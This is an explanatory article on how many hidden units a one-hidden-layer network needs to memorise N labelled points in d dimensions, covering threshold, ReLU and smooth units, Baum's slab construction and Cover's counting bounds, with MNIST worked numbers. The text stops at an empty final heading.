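# How many hidden units a one-hidden-layer network needs to fit N random points in d dimensions, and what the N/d threshold says about overfitting

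## What does it mean for a network to fit N arbitrary labels?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them so that the function's outputs match a list of examples. Each example has an input and a label, such as the class of an image. The input is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. A network with one hidden layer has a single row of m simple computing elements, called hidden units, between its input and output. It memorises, or interpolates, N labelled points when it reproduces every label exactly. Roughly N/d hidden units are enough to do this for arbitrary labels, provided the points have no special alignment.

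The number matters because networks that can memorise noise often predict well anyway. In experiments from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), standard image classifiers fitted random labels with little difficulty, even though such labels have no pattern to learn. Theorists have studied memorisation since the 1960s. In *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026) trace the recent revival of interest to the odd behaviour of test error around the interpolation threshold, the network size at which training error first reaches zero.

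### The network and its parameters

The network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m.

Hidden unit j takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of the input x, written wⱼ·x, adds a constant bⱼ called the bias, and applies a fixed function ψ to the total. The network multiplies each unit's result by an output weight aⱼ and outputs the sum. The width m is the number of hidden units.

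Two choices of ψ are especially common. A threshold unit outputs 1 when its total is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so its output depends only on which side of a hyperplane the point lies on. (A hyperplane is a flat surface of dimension d−1, such as a line when d = 2 or a plane when d = 3.) A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs the total when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Some theorems instead require a smooth ψ, such as tanh.

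Each hidden unit has d input weights, one bias and one output weight, so m units have m(d+2) parameters. Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, write this total as md + 2m. Notation varies between papers, and some use N for the number of hidden units and n for the number of points.

Fitting N labels means solving N equations, one per point, in the m(d+2) parameters of a network with m hidden units. If the equations behaved like linear ones, a solution for arbitrary labels would need at least as many parameters as equations, so m would have to be at least N/(d+2). In high dimensions this is about N/d, or one hidden unit for every d labels. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) use this parameter count to justify the order N/d in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*.

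The training set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images in 784 dimensions. For the same number of generic points in 784 dimensions, N/d is about 76.5, which rounds up to 77 units. A network with 77 units has 77 × 786 = 60,522 parameters, slightly more than the number of labels. With 76 units it has 59,736, which is 264 too few.

The equations are not linear, though, and counting parameters can mislead. Suppose ψ(t) = t, so that each unit outputs its total unchanged. The 77 units then compute a single linear function of x, which has 785 free parameters, and the other 59,737 add nothing. ReLU units have much less redundancy. Doubling a unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weight leaves the network's function unchanged, so one parameter per unit is redundant and 77 ReLU units have 60,445 effective parameters. That is still more than 60,000,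 but it does not prove that a fit exists.

### Points in general position

The rule requires the points to be in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. In the plane, no three points can share a line, and in three-dimensional space, no four can share a plane. Any d points lie on some hyperplane, so the limit can't be lower than d.

With probability one, no hyperplane contains more than d of the random points. A hyperplane through any d of them has no volume, so another point drawn independently from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on it. There are only finitely many ways to choose the points, so the probability that this happens for any choice is also zero. At the other extreme, if all N points lie on a line in two or more dimensions, a hyperplane that contains the line contains all of them.

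This alignment can greatly increase the number of units needed. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, place N points at equal steps along a line and give them labels that alternate between −1 and +1. To match these labels, the network's output must switch between rising and falling N−2 times along the line. Each ReLU unit adds at most one bend there, so the network needs at least N−2 units, whatever d is. For 60,000 points, that is at least 59,998 units, whereas the parameter count suggested 77. The points vary in only one direction, so the weights for the other 783 directions don't help fit the labels.

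General position is an all-or-nothing property, however, and Yun and colleagues point out that adding a little Gaussian noise to the inputs of any data set puts it in general position with probability one. A few hundred ReLU units then suffice for the 60,000 points that needed 59,998 when they lay on a line. But the weights must grow without limit as the noise shrinks. If they stayed bounded, a network of the same size would, in the limit, also fit the points on the line, which it can't. So a network with about N/d units can fit the labels and still compute a very contorted function.

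Authors state the condition in slightly different ways. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024), in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, require any d of the points to be linearly independent. Madden (2024), in *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations*, refers to "generic" data, meaning that the exceptions lie where some nontrivial real analytic function equals zero, a set with no volume. These differences don't matter for random points from a continuous distribution.

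### Binary labels and real labels

A binary label takes one of two values, and an assignment of binary labels to a set of points is called a dichotomy. A real label can be any number. Real labels are harder to fit because the network's output must equal each label exactly, while for binary labels it only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary.

The simplest example is a linear model without a hidden layer, f(x) = w·x, which has d weights. It can fit d points if it must reproduce arbitrary real values, and close to 2d if the labels are random and binary and only the sign of the output has to be right. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives these limits as N/d = 1 for training with the square loss, which penalises any deviation from the exact value, and N/d = 2 for the hinge loss, which penalises only outputs that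 are on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it. In 784 dimensions, the model can therefore match 784 labels exactly or the signs of about 1,568.

With a hidden layer, the gap between fitting binary labels and fitting real labels depends on the kind of unit. Threshold networks need about N/d units to fit arbitrary binary labels but about N to fit arbitrary real ones, and Dirksen and colleagues list known constructions of both sizes. On a fixed set of points, the first-layer weights of a threshold network determine only which units are on for which points. There are finitely many such on-off patterns, and within each one only the m output weights can be adjusted to produce exact values. The output of a ReLU unit varies continuously with its first-layer weights, so those weights can also help fit real values, and order N/d units are still enough.

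Sontag (1990), in *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets*, had already treated the two tasks separately. He found that direct connections from input to output double a threshold network's capacity for binary labels but not its capacity to interpolate real values.

The table gives widths proved sufficient to fit the 60,000 points in 784 dimensions. The result for smooth units is from Madden and Thrampoulidis. Bubeck and colleagues state the others, and the one for threshold units goes back to Eric Baum in 1988. The symbol ⌈N/d⌉ means N/d rounded up.

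| Hidden units | Points | Labels | Sufficient width | For 60,000 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | General position | Any binary | N/d + 3 | 80 |
| Smooth, such as tanh | Generic | Any real | Even m with md ≥ 2N | 154 |
| ReLU | General position | Any real | 4⌈N/d⌉ | 308 |
| Any ψ that is not a polynomial | Any distinct points | Any real | N | 60,000 |

These widths are guaranteed to be enough, but smaller networks may also work. For smooth units, Madden and Thrampoulidis also prove that a network with fewer than N parameters cannot fit every real labelling, wherever the points are. The smallest width that works for smooth units in this case is therefore between 77 and 154. The guaranteed width in the last row is larger because it does not assume the points are in general position. The guarantee is almost the same for threshold units with binary labels, for which *On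 the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) cites N−1 units for arbitrary points.

### Every labelling, a typical labelling, or a fit that training finds

"The network can fit N points" has at least three senses, and published capacities differ partly because authors have different ones in mind.

In the strictest sense, a network can fit N arbitrary labels if suitable weights exist for every labelling. There are 2^N ways to assign binary labels to N points, and the network fails if it cannot fit all of them. All the guarantees in the table use this definition.

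In a weaker sense, the network only has to fit typical labels, meaning that if a coin flip decides each label, suitable weights exist with probability close to one. For binary labels, this can change the answer by a sizeable factor. The linear model with 784 weights realises every dichotomy of 784 points in general position. At 785 points it misses two of the 2^785 dichotomies, so it fails in the strict sense, but it can almost certainly fit random labels until N comes near 1,568. The weaker sense makes less difference for real-valued labels. Madden notes that with smooth units and fewer parameters than labels, the labellings a network can fit form a set of measure zero, so it almost surely cannot fit a random real labelling.

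Definitions of what a network can fit also differ in which sets of points they cover. Learning theorists often measure a class of functions by its VC dimension, the size of the largest point set on which the class realises every dichotomy. Yun and colleagues stress that one favourable set of points is enough for the VC dimension, whereas their definition of memorisation capacity covers every set of distinct points. A network's VC dimension is therefore at least as large as its memorisation capacity, and can be larger. For this reason, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, call the limits that follow from VC dimension relatively weak. Sontag (1997) gives a better limit for binary labels, which holds for certain analytic families of functions and is stated in the paper's title, *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General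 Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters*. For 60,000 points, this limit is about 30,000 parameters, half of what the simple count gives.

This discussion concerns labels that need not be related to the points. A particular data set may be far easier to fit. If a hyperplane separates the two classes, one threshold unit reproduces all the labels, however many points there are. Dirksen and colleagues object to memorisation capacity as a practical guide for this reason. It requires a network fixed in advance to fit any data, whereas practitioners choose a network to suit the data they have. N/d is a width for the worst case or for pure noise, and patterned labels can need far fewer units.

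In the remaining, practical sense, a network fits the labels if training finds weights that reproduce them. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error, and it can stop at a nonzero error even when other weights would fit every label. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, therefore ask separately when a network is complex enough to interpolate the data and whether gradient descent, the standard training method, can find the interpolating weights efficiently.

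In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many samples a network can be trained to fit. They trained a network on a small sample, and each time it reached 100% training accuracy, they retrained it from scratch on a larger sample. They stopped when the network could not fit a sample even after three more attempts with new random seeds. They also checked that the training loss had settled at a minimum, to rule out runs that had ended too early. With standard optimisers, networks typically fitted significantly fewer samples than they had parameters, and even fewer when the labels were random. These results are consistent with the guarantees in the table, because weights that fit the labels can exist even if training doesn't find them. But in practice, a network with 77 units, or even 308, may be unable to learn 60,000 random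 labels.

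## Why are about N/d hidden units enough?

One can construct weights by hand that fit N arbitrary labels, even though training may fail to find them. The known constructions differ mainly in how many points they assign to each hidden unit. The simplest assigns one point to each unit, and the best assign roughly d.

### One unit per point

A hidden unit with fixed input weights and bias has one output at each of the N points, and these N numbers form a vector in N-dimensional space. The outputs of a network with m hidden units are a weighted sum of m such vectors, one per unit, with the output weights as coefficients.

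Bubeck and colleagues use this picture to show that N units always suffice if ψ is not a polynomial. In that case, networks of unlimited width can approximate any continuous function, so the vectors of all possible units must together span the N-dimensional space. Some N of these vectors therefore form a basis, and the N units that produce them can fit any labels exactly, with output weights given by an N-by-N linear system.

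If ψ is a polynomial, extra width soon stops helping, as it does when ψ(t) = t. For example, if ψ(t) = t² and the inputs lie in the plane, a network of any width computes a quadratic function with six coefficients, so it can't fit arbitrary labels on seven points.

With N ReLU units, we can fit the labels one at a time. We choose a direction w along which no two points have the same projection w·x, and number the points in order of increasing projection. We give every unit the input weights w and set the biases so that unit j switches on just before point j and outputs zero at all earlier points. We then choose the first output weight to fit the first label, the second to correct the second label without changing the first, and so on up to N. Because the units share one weight vector, the network has only 2N + d adjustable numbers, the total that Yang and Yang cite for this kind of network.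 For the 60,000 MNIST images, that is 120,784.

An ordinary network with 60,000 units has about 47 million parameters, but both recipes fit the labels using only the 60,000 output weights. The first layer only distinguishes the points from one another, and its weights can be chosen without using the labels. To fit the points with about N/d units, a network needs first-layer weights that depend on the labels too.

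### Two threshold units for d points

Baum found a way to do this for binary labels in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988). Suppose that the points are in general position, that the labels are 0 and 1, and that at most half of the points have label 1. The construction, as Bubeck and colleagues describe it, goes like this:

1. Pick d points with label 1 and pass a hyperplane through them. By general position, it touches no other data point.
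2. Shift the hyperplane a tiny distance to either side. The two copies enclose a thin slab, which contains the d chosen points and nothing else if the shift is small enough.
3. Use one threshold unit for each face of the slab, with output weights +1 and −1. Beyond the far face both units are on and cancel. Before the near face both are off. Only inside the slab is the difference 1.
4. Repeat with the next d points that have label 1, until none remain. The last batch may have fewer than d points.

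The slabs sum to 1 at every point with label 1 and to 0 at every other point. If at most half the points have label 1, ⌈N/(2d)⌉ slabs are enough, and they use 2⌈N/(2d)⌉ units. Otherwise, the slabs go around the points with label 0, and flipping the signs of the output weights and adding one unit that is always on gives the right labels.

Eight points in the plane make a small example. Put them at (t, t²) for t = 1, 2, …, 8, and give label 1 to the four with odd t and label 0 to the four with even t. They lie on a parabola, which no line meets more than twice, so they are in general position. The line through the points t = 1 and t = 3 is x₂ = 4x₁ − 3. At point t, the quantity x₂ − 4x₁ + 3 equals (t − 1)(t − 3), which is 0 at the two chosen points, −1 at t = 2 and at least 3 everywhere else. A slab reaching from −0.5 to 0.5 therefore contains only the chosen points. For t = 5 and t = 7 the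 line is x₂ = 12x₁ − 35, and the same slab thickness works. With H for the threshold function, the whole network is

f(x) = H(x₂ − 4x₁ + 3.5) − H(x₂ − 4x₁ + 2.5) + H(x₂ − 12x₁ + 35.5) − H(x₂ − 12x₁ + 34.5).

It has four hidden units, exactly N/d, and its output alternates between 1 and 0 along the parabola as the labels do.

Published versions of Baum's count differ by a unit or two. The abstract of his 1988 paper gives ⌈N/d⌉, which is 77 for the MNIST example, and adds that some dichotomies need this many. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, restate the result as 2j units for any 2jd points in general position, which covers only even widths and gives 78. Huang and Huang (1991), in *Bounds on the Number of Hidden Neurons in Multilayer Perceptrons*, rederive the count, also get 78, and attribute the small difference from Baum to their number having to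 be even. Bubeck and colleagues have no separate constant in the output, so they may also need the always-on unit, which would make 79, just under their simplified bound of N/d + 3.

The lowest of these figures is attainable, and two lemmas in Huang and Huang's paper fill the gap for odd widths. Some hyperplane passes through d of the points and leaves all the others on one side. Tilting it slightly can separate any chosen subset of those d points from the rest. A single threshold unit can therefore fit d points, and slabs can fit the remaining N − d. For MNIST this comes to 1 + 2 × 38 = 77 units, provided the output has its own constant. A few extra units hardly matter at this size, but for eight points in the plane, where N/d is 4, one extra unit is a quarter more.

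### Four ReLU units for d real labels

A slab made of threshold units gives all its points the same value, which is all that binary labels require. Real labels require d different values inside one slab. Bubeck and colleagues obtain them from pairs of almost identical ReLU units, combined as

[ReLU((u + δv)·x − b) − ReLU(u·x − b)] / δ.

The result is zero where both units are off and v·x where both are on, because the u·x − b terms cancel. The pair therefore acts as a gated linear function that outputs v·x on one side of the hyperplane u·x = b and zero on the other. This fails only at points so close to the hyperplane that the small term δv·x switches one unit and not the other. Since there are finitely many data points, a small enough δ makes the formula exact at all of them.

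We now subtract a second pair with the same u and v, whose gate opens slightly further along. Before both gates the output is zero, and beyond both gates the two copies of v·x cancel. In the slab between the gates, the output is v·x. Four ReLU units thus output v·x at the d points in the slab and zero at all the other data points. We choose v so that v·x equals the required label at each of the d points, which means solving d linear equations in d unknowns. Every point now needs to be in a slab, whatever its label, so there are ⌈N/d⌉ slabs and 4⌈N/d⌉ units.

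The proof has a small gap. Bubeck and colleagues say that general position makes the linear system solvable, but their definition allows the hyperplane to pass through the origin, in which case the system may have no solution. For example, if the two points in a slab are (1, 1) and (2, 2), v·x is twice as large at the second as at the first for every v. The gap can be fixed without extra units. If the two ReLU units of a pair differ slightly in their biases as well as their weights, the gate passes v·x + c instead of v·x. The system then has d equations and d + 1 unknowns, and general position guarantees a solution.

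On the parabola, suppose that the points t = 1 and t = 3 must have the labels 5 and −3. The equations are v₁ + v₂ = 5 and 3v₁ + 9v₂ = −3, with the solution v = (8, −3). Write s for x₂ − 4x₁ + 3, as in the threshold example, and r for 8x₁ − 3x₂. With δ = 0.05, the four units are

20 × [ReLU(s + 0.5 + 0.05r) − ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s − 0.5 + 0.05r) + ReLU(s − 0.5)].

At t = 1, s is 0 and r is 5, so the bracket is 0.75 − 0.5 and the output is 5. At t = 3, r is −3 and the bracket is 0.35 − 0.5, so the output is −3. At t = 4, s is 3 and r is −16, and the two pairs contribute −0.8 and +0.8, which cancel. The factor of 20 is 1/δ. When many points lie close to a slab, δ has to be very small, so weights with this factor become very large.

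Fitting all eight points takes four slabs and so 16 ReLU units, twice the easy bound of one unit per point. The two bounds are roughly equal in four dimensions, and the slab construction saves units only when d is above 4 and there are enough points. It uses twice as many slabs as Baum's construction, because real-valued labels have no rarer class to single out, and twice as many units per slab.

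Yun and colleagues had already adapted Baum's idea to ReLU networks for classification. With one hidden layer, their bound is 4N/d units plus four per class. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes with d = 3,072, the bound is 106 units, 40 of them for the classes. A sum of this form arises when each slab holds points of only one class, because the last batch in each class may be partly empty. They also consider hard-tanh units, which are linear between −1 and 1 and constant outside that range. One of these can replace two ReLU units, which halves the bound.

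Smooth units such as tanh don't need slabs. Madden and Thrampoulidis also use nearby pairs, which for a smooth ψ amounts to taking a derivative. As δ shrinks, a pair with input weights w + δv and w tends to ψ′(w·x) v·x. Unlike a gate, the factor ψ′(w·x) is nonzero at practically every point, so each pair affects the output at all N data points at once. With m units there are m/2 pairs, each with its own v, which gives md/2 unknowns in a linear system of N equations. If md/2 is at least N, there are enough unknowns, and it remains to check whether the equations are independent.

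About N/d hidden units are enough for generic points. Madden and Thrampoulidis write the condition for independence as a real analytic function of the points and weights that must not be zero. By the definition of generic data, they only need to show that this function isn't zero everywhere. The pairs of units reach the labels exactly only in the limit, but a theorem from multivariable calculus turns the near-fit into an exact one with finite weights. The width is half the ReLU figure because two units handle d labels, while the slab construction uses four.

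### What the slabs require of the points

The slab constructions assume general position so that the hyperplane through one batch of d points misses all the other points. Vershynin notes in *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations* (2020) that this lets each hidden unit handle its own batch. The N/d count stays the same however close together the points are. Constructions for deeper networks often assume a minimum separation instead of general position, as Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues explain in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (2021).

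Slabs sometimes work even when the points are not in general position, as with randomly chosen corners of a cube. Half of a cube's corners lie on a single face, so a random set of more than about 2d corners badly violates the condition. Baum and Haussler nevertheless prove that, for large d, slabs fit every dichotomy of such a set with probability close to one, as long as it has fewer than 2^(d/3) members. They divide the corners into batches at random and show that the hyperplane needed for each batch almost certainly passes through none of the other corners.

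They need more units, about 2N/d in total, because they fix the batches before they know the labels and so set aside two units for every batch. Each batch also has to be smaller than d, by a factor of 1 − 10/ln d. Even in a billion dimensions a batch holds only about d/2 points, so for practical sizes the theorem is mostly a proof of principle. Huang and Huang work out by hand that four threshold units can realise every dichotomy of the 16 corners of a four-dimensional cube, while their bound for arbitrary points gives 15.

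The method needs more units when the points all lie in a flat subspace. If the subspace has r dimensions and the points are in general position within it, a hyperplane of the full space cuts the subspace in a flat of dimension r − 1, which can contain only r of the points. Each slab then covers r points, so the count rises from N/d to N/r. For 60,000 points in a ten-dimensional subspace, that is 6,000 threshold units, whether the surrounding space has 11 dimensions or 784. On a line, r is 1, so the method needs order N units, as Rajput and colleagues point out.

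A bound of this order for arbitrary distinct points is older than Baum's construction. In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989), Cybenko credits Nils Nilsson, whose book *Learning Machines* dates from 1965, with an early proof that one hidden layer can divide any finite set of points into any two parts. Huang and Huang show that N − 1 threshold units are enough, even for real labels, if the output has its own constant term. A hyperplane can cut off the point farthest from the origin, because all the others lie in a ball whose surface passes through that point. One unit uses this hyperplane, the point is removed, and the process repeats until a single point is left, which gives N − 1 units.

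Each unit is on for its own point and off for all the points removed later. Every unit is off at the last point, so the output constant can be set to that point's label. We can then go backwards through the order of removal and choose each unit's output weight to fit the label of its own point, much as in the ReLU recipe with a shared direction.

Some sets of N points need at least N − 1 threshold units. If the points lie on a line and their labels alternate, the output must jump N − 1 times, and each unit adds at most one jump. An extra dimension can reduce the number of units needed. The eight points on the parabola would need seven units if they were flattened onto a line with the same alternating labels, but four are enough when they stay on the parabola.

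Sontag found two ways to roughly halve the number of hidden units needed for arbitrary points and binary labels. One is to add direct connections from input to output, which add a linear function of x to the network's output. Along a line, the output of k threshold units is a staircase with k jumps, so it can change sign k times, enough for k + 1 points with alternating labels. The linear term tilts all k + 1 steps, so each step can cross zero too. This allows 2k + 1 sign changes in all, and the network can handle any 2k + 2 points. For real labels, the linear term only raises the number of points from k + 1 to k + 2, because all the steps share one slope, which is just one more adjustable number.

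The other way is to use sigmoid units, which are smooth steps such as tanh. A very steep sigmoid resembles a threshold unit, and a stretched one is nearly linear over the range of the data. One sigmoid unit can therefore replace the direct connections while the other k − 1 act as thresholds, so the network can fit at least 2k points. For 60,000 points anywhere in space, 30,000 sigmoid units are enough, compared with 59,999 threshold units. With real-valued labels, k sigmoid units can match any labels on any 2k − 1 points as closely as desired.

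Sontag showed that, in the plane, k threshold units can realise every dichotomy of some set of 2k + 1 points, and that direct connections raise this number to 4k + 3 and sigmoid units raise it to 4k − 1. He conjectured that either change would improve Baum's bound by at least a factor of two in every dimension, but his argument relied on a fact about arrangements of points in the plane that fails in three or more dimensions.

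## Why can far fewer units not do it?

Slabs need about N/d hidden units. Showing that no other construction could use far fewer, say a tenth as many, requires an argument that covers every possible choice of weights. For threshold units and binary labels, a counting argument does this. A network that can fit every labelling of N points must be able to produce 2^N labellings, and a network with too few units produces fewer.

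### How many labellings one unit can produce

A threshold unit without a bias separates points by a hyperplane through the origin, w·x = 0. Suppose N points in d dimensions are in general position, which here means that any d of them, taken as vectors, are linearly independent. The number of dichotomies of these points that the unit can produce, C(N, d), then depends only on N and d, and a recursion gives its value.

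Suppose we add a new point z to N old ones. Every dichotomy that the unit can produce on the old points extends to at least one dichotomy of all N + 1 points. It extends to two exactly when some hyperplane that produces it passes through z. If there is such a hyperplane, a slight tilt can put z on either side without changing which side any old point is on. Conversely, if two hyperplanes split the old points identically but have z on opposite sides, we can turn one gradually into the other while keeping the old split, and the hyperplane must pass through z on the way.

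So the number of extra dichotomies is the number that hyperplanes through z can produce on the old points. Such a hyperplane contains the whole line from the origin through z. Only the positions of the points perpendicular to that line matter, which leaves N points in d − 1 dimensions. Therefore

C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

A single point has two labellings, so C(1, d) = 2. In one dimension w can only be positive or negative, so C(N, 1) = 2. The recursion is the rule behind Pascal's triangle, and its solution is

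C(N, d) = 2 Σₖ binom(N − 1, k), with k running from 0 to d − 1,

where binom(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1.

| Points | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | All dichotomies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 64 |

The formula is usually named after Thomas Cover, who published it in a journal in 1965, but it is much older. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), Cover credits the proof to the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli and lists several people who had already applied it to threshold units. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the two- and three-dimensional cases to Jakob Steiner in 1826. Steiner and Schläfli were counting the regions formed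 when planes through a common point divide space. Counting dichotomies is the same problem, because each data point x defines a hyperplane w·x = 0 in the space of weights, and the label of x flips when w crosses it. Each region therefore corresponds to one dichotomy.

A bias is a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so a unit with a bias can produce C(N, d + 1) dichotomies. If the points are not in general position, the number is smaller. For the eight corners of a cube, the formula gives 128, but only 104 of the 256 dichotomies are separable. Nobody has found an exact formula for the number of separable dichotomies of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, according to *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026), which improves the lower bound.

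### Two random labels per weight

At N = 2d, exactly half of all dichotomies are separable. The table shows 8 of 16 for four points in two dimensions and 32 of 64 for six points in three. This follows from the symmetry of Pascal's triangle. The sum for C(2d, d) includes the first d of the 2d numbers in a row, which add up to half the row's total.

The fraction of separable dichotomies, C(N, d)/2^N, is also the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Cover used this to show that when randomly labelled points arrive one by one, the largest number the unit can separate has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get d heads. Its mean and median are both 2d, and he proposed 2d as the natural capacity of the unit, or two labels per weight.

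In 784 dimensions the mean is 1,568 and the standard deviation is about 40. A unit without a bias can separate 1,450 randomly labelled points with a probability of about 99.9%, but for 1,700 points the probability is below 0.1%. The transition narrows relative to the mean as d grows, and Orhan (2014) gives a bell-curve approximation to it in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) relies on this sharpness for a test that recognises threshold units by their outputs. Given more than (2 + ε)d input-output pairs, the outputs of a random function are almost never linearly separable, whereas those of a threshold unit always are. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner rederived the 2d using statistical physics, as Urbanczik (2002) explains in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*.

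The VC dimension of the same unit is only d, half its capacity for random labels, because the unit cannot produce some labelings of the points once N exceeds d.

Cover's count also applies to curved surfaces whose equations are linear in the adjustable coefficients. Straight lines in the plane have three coefficients and separate about six randomly labelled points. Quadratic curves, such as ellipses and hyperbolas, have six coefficients, so they separate about twelve points.

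Freezing the hidden layer is therefore very inefficient. If only the m output weights can be adjusted, the network is linear in them and can separate at most about 2m randomly labelled points, whatever the input dimension. Fitting 60,000 random labels would take about 30,000 hidden units.

### Counting the labellings of m units

Now let m threshold units, each with a bias, have adjustable weights. Each unit produces one of at most C(N, d + 1) dichotomies, so the hidden layer has at most C(N, d + 1)^m on-off patterns. Within one pattern, each data point becomes a list of m zeros and ones. The output weights and a threshold separate these lists by a hyperplane, which allows at most C(N, m + 1) labellings. The whole network can therefore produce at most

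C(N, d + 1)^m × C(N, m + 1)

labellings, and this has to be at least 2^N if the network is to fit all of them.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) multiplies the units' dichotomies in this way, using the simpler bound (eN/(d + 1))^(d+1) for each hidden unit, where e is about 2.718. After taking logarithms, the condition becomes

N ≤ m(d + 1) log₂(eN/(d + 1)) + log₂ C(N, m + 1).

The last term is small in high dimensions, so m must be at least of order N/(d log(N/d)).

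For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, one unit can split the points into two classes in at most about 2^6,025 ways, or 7.7 bits for each of its 785 parameters. Nine units can produce fewer than 2^54,400 of the 2^60,000 possible labellings, which is less than one in 2^5,600, so almost every labelling needs at least ten units. Baum's counting bound in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* uses log₂ N instead of the logarithm of N/d, so it only shows that at least five units are needed.

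Slabs need 77 units for the same points, so a wide gap remains, partly because the count allows for every arrangement of points, including very favourable ones. *Bounds on the learning capacity of some multi-layer networks* (1989), by Mitchison and Durbin, gives a similar upper limit, which for one output is d(m + 1) log(m + 1) points. Kowalczyk, in *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks* (1993), uses results by Akito Sakurai to show that a large network can fit every labelling of some sets whose number of points exceeds 2md by a factor of about log₂ m. A lower bound on m that holds for every set of points must therefore include the logarithm.

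A logarithmic saving is also possible on any points in general position if the network has many outputs. Baum's paper describes a network that assigns an arbitrary string of binary labels to each point. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions with six labels per point, his formula gives 306 hidden units. Six separate networks, one for each label, would need 77 units each, or 462 in total.

Counting dichotomies exactly has proved much harder for networks than for a single unit. Cover listed the capacities of networks as future work in 1964, and in *Notes on Classification Capacities* (1965) he worked out some low-dimensional cases and bounds for the rest. Kowalczyk still described the general problem as open in 1993. One difficulty is that the count is no longer the same for every set of N points in general position, even with two hidden units in the plane.

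### The worst case: points along a curve

We can remove the logarithm from the worst-case bound by finding a single set of points that is hard enough to fit. The parabola from the previous section generalises to the moment curve, whose points are (t, t², …, t^d). We choose N points on this curve with increasing positive values of t and label them alternately 0 and 1.

On this curve a hidden unit's total, w·x + b, is a polynomial in t of degree at most d. It has at most d roots, so the unit switches on or off at most d times along the curve. No hyperplane contains more than d of the points, for the same reason, so they are in general position. The network's output can change only where some unit switches, which happens at most md times. Alternating labels change N − 1 times. Hence

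m ≥ (N − 1)/d.

For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, the bound is 76.5, so the network needs at least 77 threshold units, the same number Baum found sufficient. For the eight points on the parabola, the bound is 3.5, so the four-unit network from the previous section is the smallest possible.

Kowalczyk went further and counted every dichotomy that a threshold network can produce on such points. A dichotomy of points along a curve is determined by the first label and the places where the label changes. With k changes there are 2 binom(N − 1, k) possibilities. He proved that m units can produce all dichotomies with up to md changes and no others, if the output has its own constant. The total is C(N, md + 1), the same as for one unit with a bias in md dimensions. The eight points on the parabola give these numbers:

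| Threshold units | Largest number of changes | Dichotomies, out of 256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 58 |
| 2 | 4 | 198 |
| 3 | 6 | 254 |
| 4 | 7 | 256 |

Three units miss only the two alternating labellings. The worst case can therefore be very rare, and typical labellings need fewer units. If a coin flip decides each label, about half of the neighbouring pairs differ, so a network needs only about N/(2d) units. For 60,000 points on the moment curve in 784 dimensions, 38 units can fit about 5% of all labellings, and 39 units can fit all but about one in a million. The remaining 38 of Baum's 77 units are needed only for the rare labellings with far more changes than chance would produce.

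Kowalczyk also found that the full count requires every input to be connected to every hidden unit. By Descartes's rule of signs, a polynomial has no more positive roots than nonconstant terms, so a unit that lacks one input connection can switch at most d − 1 times. Each first-layer weight accounts for at most one change of label, and the simple parameter count is almost exact on this curve.

A little noise made the hard case in the first section, points on a straight line, easy, but it doesn't help here. If a hyperplane splits points in general position, it still splits them the same way after any small enough movement. Kowalczyk proves that a small movement can't create new dichotomies either, so the network's count stays the same as long as the points remain in general position. All arrangements close to the moment curve are therefore equally hard, and random points have a positive, though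 possibly tiny, probability of forming one.

His capacity results rest on that fact. Kowalczyk (1997), in *Estimates of Storage Capacity of Multilayer Perceptron with Thresholdlogic Hidden Units*, states that a network can fit every dichotomy of N random points, with probability one over the points, only if N ≤ md + 1. If it has to fit only half of the dichotomies, the limit is 2(md + 1). But because the result must hold with probability one, a single unfavorable arrangement can determine the limit, so these figures don't locate the threshold for ordinary random points. In 1993 Kowalczyk left open whether other arrangements always allow at least as many dichotomies as the moment curve, though he thought the evidence suggested they do. For large networks, some arrangements allow many more, and the VC dimension is then larger than his capacity, whereas with one unit it is smaller.

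The moment-curve argument depends on the flat steps of threshold units. Between two switches, a ReLU network's output is a polynomial in t, which can change sign up to d more times. For smooth units, the best comparable limit is Sontag's 1997 theorem, which gives a minimum of 30,000 parameters for 60,000 points, or 39 units in 784 dimensions. The hard sets of points in his theorem are open, so here too the fit remains impossible if the points move slightly. A slightly weaker version covers piecewise-analytic functions.

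### Exact real labels

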